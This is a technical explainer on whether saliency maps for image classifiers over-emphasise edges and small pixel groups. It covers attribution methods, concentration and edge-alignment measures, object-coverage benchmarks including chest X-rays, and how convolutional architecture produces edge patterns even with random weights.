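# Do saliency maps over-emphasise edges and small groups of pixels? Evidence and tests for image classifiers

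## What is a saliency map, and what would count as over-emphasis?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as dog breeds, vehicles and household objects. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights of those units. The raw score for a class is its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the logits are 9 for "Pomeranian", 7 for "tennis ball" and far lower for every other class, the first two probabilities are about 88% and 12%.

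A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each pixel in an image a score for its importance to one of those outputs. A saliency method computes such a map from a model and an image. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a classifier, and doctors may use them to judge whether to trust one. Many maps look odd, though, because they highlight an object's outline or scattered dots and leave most of the object dark. Either the classifier really depends on the highlighted pixels or the method produced the pattern itself.

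Occlusion is one way to make a saliency map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded, at each position, the probability that their network gave to the correct breed. The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions. When the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view, that probability dropped and the top label became "tennis ball". Plotting the drop at every position gives a saliency map with a bright patch over the face.

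Occlusion requires running the network once for every position of the square. Most other methods use the network's internal computations and need only one or a few passes. In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, and S(x) is the logit of the class in question.

### Methods that work backwards from the logit

The oldest of these for deep image classifiers is the gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It uses the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, which one backward pass computes for all pixels. Each pixel gets the largest absolute derivative among its colour channels. The reasoning starts from a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near the given image it behaves roughly like a linear function whose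 weights are these derivatives. A gradient map therefore measures how much a tiny change in a pixel would change the logit, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the logit.

Gradient times input is meant to measure each pixel's contribution to the output. It scores each pixel by xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, which *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

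Both scores fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the standard network operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x no importance, although x is the only thing that moved the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′, which stands for the absence of features, to the actual image:

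IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case, with x′ = 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals S(x) − S(x′). In general, the scores of all pixels add up to this difference. For images, the usual reference input is all black. A black pixel does not differ from this reference, so the factor in front of the integral is zero and the pixel's score is zero too. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this effect on an ImageNet classifier and notes that any constant reference gives zero scores to pixels of its own colour.

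SmoothGrad deals with another weakness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivative for a single pixel can swing widely between two images that a person cannot tell apart. They add random noise to the image n times, compute a map M for each noisy copy and take the average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little further difference. The procedure can be added to any gradient-based method.

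Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes the backward pass. The ordinary gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU unit only if the unit's forward input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive. Suppose four units have forward inputs 2, 3, −1 and −4, and the signals arriving from the layer above are 0.4, −0.5, 1.1 and −0.1. The ordinary gradient passes on 0.4, −0.5, 0 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The result is no longer the gradient of anything, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, but the pictures are much sharper. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out that they also have many more zero pixels than plain gradient maps.

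Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output score as a fixed sum to share out. In the scheme of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, each unit hands its relevance R down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. If a unit with relevance 3 received contributions of 4 and −1, it passes back 4 and −1, which still total 3. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator so that it never comes close to zero. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) states this rule compactly.

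Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the scheme's basic rule gives exactly gradient times input in a network built from piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs, provided that the denominator includes the units' constant terms. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same identity for VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier. Maps from this scheme and from gradient times input may therefore not be independent evidence.

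Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of small grids, A¹, A² and so on, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the derivative of the logit over each grid to get one weight αₖ per grid, then combine:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches over the image. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covered the cat and the map for "boxer" covered the dog, whereas guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for both classes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps to get fine detail inside the coarse region.

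### Methods that hide parts of the image

Occlusion hides one square at a time. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once and at random. It draws a coarse random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. After many such masks, the score of a pixel is the average class probability over the masked images in which that pixel remained visible:

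RISEᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ]

Here f is the class probability, m is a random mask and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The method needs no access to the network's internals. Petsiuk and colleagues chose smooth masks partly because masking single pixels independently can make the classifier's scores vary erratically.

A method's resolution limits what it can show. Occlusion, RISE and Grad-CAM work in blocks of pixels, so they can't trace a contour one pixel wide or pick out an isolated dot, even when the classifier depends on that detail. The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation score single pixels, and most complaints about outlines and scattered dots are about these methods.

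### Edge filters

An edge is a place in an image where brightness or colour changes sharply. Long before neural networks became common, engineers marked edges with fixed formulas that compare each pixel with its neighbours. The Sobel filter takes the 3 × 3 block around a pixel and subtracts the left column from the right, counting the middle row double. It also subtracts the top row from the bottom, counting the middle column double, then takes the square root of the sum of the two differences squared. The Laplace filter adds the four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the central pixel.

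In a patch where every row has the pixel values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, a dark area meets a bright one. For a pixel in the third column, the Sobel difference is (90 − 10) × (1 + 2 + 1) = 320 from left to right and zero from top to bottom. The Laplace value is 10 + 90 + 10 + 10 − 4 × 10 = 80. The outermost columns lack a neighbour on one side, so they are blank in the table.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
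|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Sobel | | 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 | |
| Laplace | | 0 | 80 | −80 | 0 | |

Both filters ignore flat areas, however dark or bright, and respond only at the step. On the photograph of the Pomeranian, they would trace the dog, the ball and anything else with a sharp boundary. Neither filter uses a classifier, so the output can serve as a control map, a map made without the trained model for comparison with a saliency map. The comparison is useful because the two maps can look strikingly alike, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

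### Three claims that often run together

Suppose that a map for the Pomeranian lights up the contour of the head and leaves the fur dark. Someone who says that the map "focuses on edges" may mean any of these:

- **The map is concentrated.** Most of its total score lies on edges, or on a small share of the pixels.
- **The model relies on those pixels.** Changing them, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes the output.
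- **The method puts them there.** The pattern is an artefact and would appear whatever the model had learned.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Concentration can be calculated from the map itself, though displaying the map takes some care. Smilkov and colleagues note that a few pixels often have gradients far above the average, so a map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps the highest values. They found a cap at the 99th percentile sufficient. Testing whether the classifier relies on a contour means altering the contour, running the network again and checking the logit. This kind of experiment can mislead because the alteration may add something new. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region pasted on a plain canvas, which a classifier may well mistake for a balloon. Testing the claim about the method means changing the model. If the contour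 remains after someone has changed or removed what the network learned, the network's learning did not produce it.

None of the three implies another. For example, if a method draws contours for every network and a particular network happens to rely on contours, the map is correct for that network by luck.

A saliency map over-emphasises edges, or a few pixels, when it gives them more weight than the model does. Judging a bright outline on the map therefore requires measuring how much the model relies on that outline. Suppose a dog's contour holds 70% of the map's score. If blurring the contour removes most of the logit's support for "Pomeranian", and recolouring the fur does almost nothing, the map is fair. If blurring the contour barely changes the logit but recolouring the fur changes it substantially, the map over-emphasises the contour. A method can also respond to the model and still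 exaggerate the edges that the model uses.

Claims about a saliency map are easily confused with claims about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients, with a black reference input, to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The rims of the lesions got positive scores and their interiors negative ones, and the researchers inferred that the network "focusses on the boundary of the lesion". That is a conclusion about the model drawn from a pattern in the map, and they don't report running the network on images with the boundaries altered.

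Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the method or artefacts of altering the image. They therefore set out conditions that any sound method should meet. For example, two networks with identical outputs on every input must receive identical maps. They argue that meeting the conditions rules out artefacts of the method. That seems too strong, because the conditions leave the choice of reference input open, and they remark in the same paper that a black one may give cleaner pictures of "edge" features.

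Looking at more maps does not settle the matter either. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies three methods to a photograph of a dog beside a book, which VGG-16 labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. This disagreement shows that the choice of method matters, but without a ground truth for what the network used, we cannot tell which map, if any, is faithful.

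### Maps that leave out most of the object

A classifier doesn't need to use the whole object, so a good saliency map may not cover all of it, though people tend to expect it to. For one photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that their network was most sensitive to the wheel, even though the most strongly activated feature in an upper layer responded to lettering on the car. A map that showed little besides the wheel would have explained that decision well. Experiments can test whether a classifier can recognise an image from even less, such as a few scattered pixels.

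The evidence a network uses may also lie outside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may recognise cows by the grass, or a car by the road under it. Scoring a map by its overlap with a hand-drawn box around the car measures agreement with a human annotator, and they note that it would penalise the map for correctly highlighting the road.

The observation that maps may miss much of the object dates back to the first gradient maps. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to use their maps to locate objects, and wrote that a map "might capture only the most discriminative part of an object", so keeping just the brightest pixels might not pick out the whole object. They offered this tentatively, as the reason for an extra processing step, and did not test it. The paper attributes the problem to the classifier, because some parts of an object distinguish its class from others better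 than the rest do. It does not consider that the method used to compute the map might itself favour those pixels.

The extra step uses colour to recover the rest of the object. It builds a colour model of the object from pixels in the top 5% of the map's scores, and one of the background from pixels in the bottom 30%. A standard segmentation algorithm, GraphCut, then labels every pixel as object or background, and the largest connected region of object pixels is taken as the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which allowed five guesses per image, this procedure had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on more than image labels, had an error of 29.9%, and the same group's 2012 entry, trained with full supervision, had 50.0%. This suggests that the brightest pixels fell on the object often enough to be a useful starting point, but the contest score doesn't measure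 how much of the object they covered before the colour step.

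## How are concentration and edge alignment measured, and do maps cover whole objects?

A saliency map can have most of its high scores on an object and still have low scores across most of that object. It takes separate measurements to show how concentrated the scores are, how closely they follow edges and how much of the object they cover. Measuring edge alignment requires the photograph as well as the map, and measuring coverage requires an outline or box drawn around the object.

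### Concentration

Let a₁ to aₙ be the absolute scores of the n pixels. The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, ranks the scores from smallest to largest and computes

G = Σₖ (2k − n − 1) a₍ₖ₎ / (n Σₖ a₍ₖ₎)

where a₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest score. Equal scores give 0. If one pixel holds everything, G is (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 for a full-sized image.

Suppose a map has ten pixels, one with a score of 0.91 and nine with a score of 0.01 each, so the total is 1. The nine small scores have weights from −9 to 7, which add up to −9, so they contribute −0.09. The large score has a weight of 9 and contributes 8.19. Dividing the sum, 8.10, by 10 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.81.

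Entropy treats the map as a probability distribution. With pᵢ = aᵢ / Σₕ aₕ, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Low entropy means high concentration. The quantity 2ᴴ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally bright pixels that would have the same entropy. A third measure, the half-score share, is the smallest share of pixels that together hold at least half the total score.

| Measure | One pixel at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | Ten equal pixels |
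|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.72 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Equivalent number of pixels, 2ᴴ | 1.6 | 10 |
| Half-score share | 10% | 50% |

No natural cut-off defines when a map is too concentrated, so a control map is useful for comparison. A map of random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, has a Gini coefficient of about 0.33, and the top 29% of its pixels hold half the total score.

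None of these measures depends on where the scores are in the map. Suppose a map of 100 × 100 pixels gives the same score to 625 pixels and zero to the rest. Those pixels could form a 25 × 25 block, or they could be spread out singly at every fourth row and column. The Gini coefficient, the entropy and the half-score share are identical in both cases.

Telling the block from the dots requires a measure that looks at neighbours. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) use contiguity, which is the share of cells in the highest-scored sixteenth of the map that have at least one neighbour also in that sixteenth. The block scores 1 and the dots score 0. But an unbroken outline one pixel wide also scores 1, so contiguity can't distinguish an outline from a filled shape. Counting the selected pixels whose four direct neighbours are all selected would distinguish them, because 529 of the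 solid block's 625 pixels (85%) meet that condition and almost none in a thin outline do.

### Concentrated maps that are not better maps

Trędowicz and colleagues compared saliency methods on VideoMamba, a family of networks that classify short video clips. The maps score cells on a coarse grid in every frame. READ, their own method, traces the network's output back to these cells in a single forward pass. MambaLRP adapts relevance propagation to the same kind of network. They added two control maps that use neither the network nor the video. One is always brightest in the centre of the frame, and the other is random. The table gives their results on Something-Something v2, a set of clips of people handling objects. The last column shows the share of annotated frames in which the highest-scored point fell inside a box around a hand or object.

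| Map | Half-score share | Contiguity | Highest point inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 36.4% | 1.00 | 70% |
| Random | 29.3% | 0.21 | 44% |
| Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) | 17.6% | 0.77 | 66% |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.8% | 0.51 | 70% |
| MambaLRP | 6.6% | 0.87 | 90% |
| READ | 1.9% | 0.90 | 81% |

The centre map has perfect contiguity even though it ignores the model. As the researchers point out, contiguity therefore measures a map's shape, not whether the map is true to the model. The random map's contiguity of 0.21 is roughly what chance predicts. If one cell in sixteen is selected at random, a selected cell with four neighbours has a 23% chance of having at least one selected neighbour.

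READ's maps are by far the most concentrated, but some of that comes from processing after the main calculation. The method keeps only the 96 internal channels with the largest weights in each block of the network. It also shrinks the score of any cell on which different parts of the network disagree. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the maps' sparsity to these two steps. Leaving them out barely changed the result of a test that restores and removes the highest-scored cells. The result was 0.393 without them and 0.390 with them on Something-Something v2, and 0.443 without them and 0.452 with them on Kinetics-400, a set of clips of human actions. MambaLRP, with less concentrated maps, scored higher than READ on both datasets. So a method's designers can make its maps much sparser with little change in faithfulness, which is how well the scores match the pixels' effect on the model.

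Still images give a similar result. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, compared four methods that produce coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer. One of them, Eigen-CAM, finds the main pattern of variation in that layer and displays it, without using the class score. The formula they give for concentration is

S = 1 − Σᵢ aᵢ / √(n Σᵢ aᵢ²)

which is 0.65 for the uneven ten-pixel example and 0 for equal scores. Eigen-CAM had the most concentrated maps in every combination of network and dataset. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it scored 0.617 and Grad-CAM 0.258.

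Caicedo and colleagues then removed the highest-scored patches and measured how far the class probability fell. Eigen-CAM had the smallest average fall, 0.582 against 0.614 for Grad-CAM, and came last in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset they list. The gap is small, and Eigen-CAM came first on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Even so, concentration can't be used as a substitute for faithfulness, because the method with the most concentrated maps did worst on average in this deletion test.

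### Alignment with edges

To measure edge alignment, first run an edge filter on the photograph and keep the strongest responses. Let B be the set of pixels within r pixels of one of these edges. The edge ratio compares the score in this band with its area:

E = (Σ of aᵢ over B / Σ of aᵢ over all pixels) / (number of pixels in B / n)

If the band covers 20% of the picture and holds 60% of the score, E is 3. An E of 1 means the map does not favour edges. E can be at most 1 divided by the band's share of the area, so the limit is 5 for a band covering 20% of the picture and 1.25 for one covering 80%. Photographs full of grass or gravel have edges almost everywhere, so they can't produce a high E unless the filter's threshold rises or r shrinks.

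A map can also have an edge ratio above 1 without scoring edges higher than the rest of the object. Suppose a dog fills a quarter of a picture, and half of the dog's area lies in the edge band because of its fur and features. The rest of the picture is smooth lawn, with 10% of its area in the band, so the band covers 20% of the whole picture. A map that scores every pixel of the dog equally, and the lawn at zero, has half its score in the band, which gives an edge ratio of 2.5. Computed only inside the dog's outline, the ratio is 1. This second ratio measures whether the map scores the dog's edges higher than the rest of the dog.

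Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) used a plain edge map as a control in *XRAI*. They observed that it looks good mainly when one object fills most of the picture, because nearly all the edges then belong to that object. In a photograph of two dogs against a busier background, the edge map selected many unrelated areas.

The other common measure is the correlation between the saliency map and the output of an edge filter. With eᵢ for the filter's value at pixel i, and ā and ē for the two averages, it is

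r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)²)

Correlating the saliency map with the edge filter's output needs no threshold, but the result is very sensitive to small shifts. Suppose that, in a row of eight pixels, the filter responds only at the fourth and the saliency map highlights only the fifth. A viewer would say that the map traces the edge, yet the correlation is −0.14. The edge ratio, using a band of two pixels on either side of the edge, is 1.6, the highest value possible in that row. Blurring both maps slightly before comparing them reduces the problem. Rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the ordering, keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the result.

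Both measures come out low for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, whatever the network uses, so a low value there is no evidence that the network ignores outlines. (The Fourier slope, which describes how much of a map's variation is fine detail, belongs with the discussion of scattered dots.)

### What the display changes

Software usually rescales a saliency map's raw scores, cuts off extreme values and assigns colours before displaying the map. Each step can make the same map look more or less concentrated.

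The first step is often to take absolute values, which hides whether a pixel is evidence for or against a class. Kapishnikov and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for the class "cat" on a picture of a cat and a dog. Both animals contained positive and negative pixels, but the scores inside the cat's box had a positive sum and those inside the dog's box a negative one. A map of absolute values would highlight both animals. Absolute values also prevent neighbouring scores from cancelling. Four neighbouring pixels with scores of 3, −3, 2 and −2 add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 10, and the same happens at an edge with positive scores on one side and negative scores on the other. Showing only positive scores, as Grad-CAM does, avoids this confusion but leaves out the evidence against the class.

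Clipping has the largest effect on apparent concentration. In the ten-pixel example, a linear grey scale shows one white pixel and nine that are almost black. If the software caps all scores at 0.02, the bright pixel becomes only twice as bright as the others, and the Gini coefficient of the displayed map falls from 0.81 to 0.08. A cap at the 99th percentile, which Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient for gradient maps, is milder but still gives about 500 pixels of a 224 × 224 image the same maximum brightness, however much their scores differ.

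Many programs also rescale every map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. A map with scores between 0.500 and 0.501 then has the same contrast as one with scores between 0 and 1, and a viewer can't tell that its scores are nearly equal. Keeping only the top-ranked pixels removes the differences in score entirely. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) sets the top K% of pixels in each map to 1 and the rest to 0, to test whether a pixel's value stays the same when noise changes the image. This suits the paper's purpose, but it makes every map highlight the same area for a given K.

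A rainbow colour scale passes through several distinct hues, so a gradual change in the scores can look like a series of rings with sharp borders. Laying a half-transparent map over the photograph leaves the photograph's outlines visible, and viewers may mistake them for part of the map. Concentration and edge alignment should therefore be measured on the raw scores, before any of these steps.

### How much of the object do maps cover?

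Most measurements of coverage come from research on weakly supervised object localisation. In this task, a network learns only from class labels, such as "duck", and researchers then use its map to locate the duck. They usually start with class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. CAM highlights the regions where the last convolutional layer supports the class.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) tested CAM and five later methods, most of which aim to spread the map over more of the object. Some hide random parts of the training pictures, and others erase the map's brightest regions so that the network has to learn from the rest. For each test picture, the researchers rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold and drew the tightest box around the largest connected region. They counted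 a result as correct if the box's intersection over union with an annotated box was at least 0.5. This measure is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For OpenImages, which has exact object outlines, they scored individual pixels instead, using average precision. As a control that needed no learning, they used a smooth blob in the centre of every picture.

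| Map | ImageNet, boxes | CUB birds, boxes | OpenImages, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best later method on that dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on a few annotated pictures | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

CAM therefore beat a blob that ignores the picture by only 9 to 13 points. No later method improved on CAM by more than 0.2 points on average across the three datasets, although earlier papers reported gains of up to 13 points on the bird pictures.

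Much of the later methods' apparent progress over CAM came from the choice of threshold. On a picture of a duck, CAM's map peaked sharply at the face, while two of the later methods spread their scores over the body. With one fixed threshold for all methods, the flatter maps produce larger boxes and seem to cover the duck better. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold, the differences in box quality mostly disappeared.

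The choice of network version also matters. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM on a ResNet-50 reached a box accuracy of 70.4% on the birds and 64.1% on ImageNet when the version was selected using annotated boxes, but 33.0% and 46.3% when it was selected using classification alone. Good coverage scores thus depend partly on human annotations that the method is supposed to do without.

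Box scores are the same for an outline as for a filled shape, so only pixel-level measures can reveal an empty interior. If a map marks only the one-pixel-wide rim of a 50 × 50 pixel square object, the tightest box around the rim matches the object perfectly and the intersection over union is 1, even though the rim contains just 196 of the object's 2,500 pixels, or 8%. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) averages box accuracy over overlap thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which rewards tighter boxes but still gives an outline the same score as a filled shape.

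Tests that look at the single highest point ask even less of a map, since one bright dot in the right place is enough. The centre map in the video comparison passed such a test in 70% of frames, as often as Integrated Gradients and more often than Layer-CAM. Another variant, the grid pointing game, puts pictures of different classes side by side and measures the share of positive score that falls on the right one. Anani and colleagues give it as

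Lᵢ = positive score inside picture i / positive score in the whole grid

The grid pointing game tests whether a map highlights the right class but doesn't measure how much of the object the map covers, so a map that shows only the outline of the right dog would get a perfect score.

### Chest X-rays

CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, allows saliency maps to be compared with experts. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the outline, and a benchmark radiologist scores a hit if the point they chose does. Saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, generally perform worse than radiologists on these images, and do worst on findings that are small or have complicated shapes.

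In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer classifier, EfficientNetV2-S, and with their own network, MedicalPatchNet. Their network cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each one separately and averages the logits. The map shows each patch's logit, and therefore exactly what that patch added to the result. MedicalPatchNet classified the ten findings about as well as EfficientNetV2-S (0.907 and 0.908, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The table gives hit rates for half of the findings and the average over all ten.

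| Finding | Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-S | MedicalPatchNet, patch logits | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.933 |
| Average of all ten | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

The figures for lung lesions and collapsed lungs come from few cases and have wide margins of error. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. When Wienholt and colleagues calculated overlap for correctly detected findings only, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) came first with 0.238, and MedicalPatchNet reached at most 0.168. Even the best of these maps matched the radiologists' outlines poorly.

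Levels are similar in other medical fields. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on a test of the map's highest point. In five of the 14 studies it covers, the only support for the explanations was that they looked plausible. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* likewise judges maps of brain tumours by visual inspection and ranks Score-CAM and a fast version of XRAI highest. Yet Score-CAM's map for one scan showed three tumour regions when the scan had two.

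### Filling in the object with regions

XRAI is designed to produce fuller maps from pixel scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues cut the photograph into segments of similar colour at six levels of coarseness, and widen each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it. They compute Integrated Gradients twice, with a black and a white reference input, so that pixels don't automatically lose their score for being dark or bright. The algorithm starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest average score per pixel. Segments are ranked by the order in which they are added.

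On ImageNet pictures with annotated object outlines, XRAI scored 0.836 on a measure of how well a map separates object from background, compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.710 for Integrated Gradients with a black reference input. XRAI's advantage over Grad-CAM nearly vanished when Kapishnikov and colleagues instead blurred each picture, restored the highest-ranked areas and tracked the network's class probability. In that test, XRAI scored 0.749 and Grad-CAM 0.760 on one network, and 0.720 and 0.703 respectively on another.

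XRAI's better coverage comes partly from the segmentation, which doesn't depend on the classifier. If a segment of 100 pixels has a score of 1 on 20 pixels along its border and 0 elsewhere, XRAI gives the whole segment the average score of 0.2. The filled shape is easier to read, and adding up the scores cancels positive and negative noise. But if the network used only the border, the map would no longer show that.

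### Why overlap measures agreement with people

A correct map can miss the annotated object, as when a network recognises a car by the road under it. It can also mark only part of the object. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, where a radiologist outlines the whole heart but saliency maps typically mark the parts of its edge that best reveal its size. Such a map scores poorly on overlap, although the position of the edge is what shows that the heart is too big. They suggest that this explains part of the gap, but did not test it by altering the edges.

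They also describe an imaginary classifier that detects fractures only from a letter printed on the X-ray, because every picture with a fracture happens to carry an "R" and every other picture an "L". A faithful map would highlight the letter and miss every fracture, so it would get a lower localisation score than a useless map that highlights random bones and sometimes hits a fracture. In a similar real example, the network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and all four saliency methods highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition.

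Choe and colleagues use probabilities to show that a map can represent the evidence for a class exactly and still fail to cover the object. Ducks usually appear on water, and their feet are often out of sight, so a patch of water can be better evidence for the label "duck" than a patch showing a duck's foot. If a map gives every patch exactly the probability of "duck" given its content, any threshold low enough to include the feet will then include the water too. They prove that no threshold can recover the object from such a map whenever some part of the background is stronger evidence for the class than some part of the object.

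MedicalPatchNet shows how large the difference can be. Its patch logits add up to the network's decision by construction, so its map divides that decision among the patches without error. Yet the map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outlines only 48.5% of the time, far below the radiologists' own 81.4%. The patches are coarse, at 64 × 64 pixels, which probably causes some misses on small findings. Still, a low overlap score alone does not prove that a saliency method left out what the classifier used.

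## Why can a saliency method draw edges whatever the model has learned?

A saliency map can trace an object neatly without reflecting anything the classifier has learned. For example, several saliency methods still draw a recognisable dog from a photograph of a dog when the network has random weights and classifies no better than chance. Researchers have traced this to three causes: the arithmetic of convolutional layers, multiplication by the pixel values, and backward rules that replace the true gradient.

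### The gradient of a single convolutional layer

Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient of a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results (sum-pooling). In one dimension, with weights w₋₁, w₀ and w₁ on the left, centre and right pixel, the network is

zᵢ = w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁

S(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(zᵢ)

Let aᵢ be 1 if zᵢ is positive, so that unit i is on, and 0 if the unit is off. Pixel j is the left pixel for unit j + 1, the centre pixel for unit j and the right pixel for unit j − 1. The gradient is therefore

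∂S/∂xⱼ = aⱼ₊₁w₋₁ + aⱼw₀ + aⱼ₋₁w₁

The weights are the same at every position, so the gradient can differ between two pixels only if the on/off pattern of the units around them differs. In a flat area, every unit receives the same values and has the same state. At an edge, some units switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

Suppose a signal has the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, continued at both ends, and the weights are −2, 1 and 0.5, chosen arbitrarily.

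| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter output z | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Unit | off | off | on | on | off | off |
| Gradient | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only units 3 and 4 are on. Of these, pixel 2 affects only unit 3, where it has the left weight of −2. Pixel 3 has the centre weight in unit 3 and the left weight in unit 4, so its gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient is zero in both flat stretches, so the map shows only the step, even though the weights did not come from training.

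This gradient is a true derivative. Raising pixel 2 by 0.1 lowers the output from 3.0 to 2.8, which matches its gradient of −2, and raising pixel 1 by 0.1 changes nothing. So the network relies on the pixels near the step, and any method that correctly measures the effect of small changes must mark them. The pattern is still an artefact in the sense used here, because it comes from the architecture and would appear without any learning.

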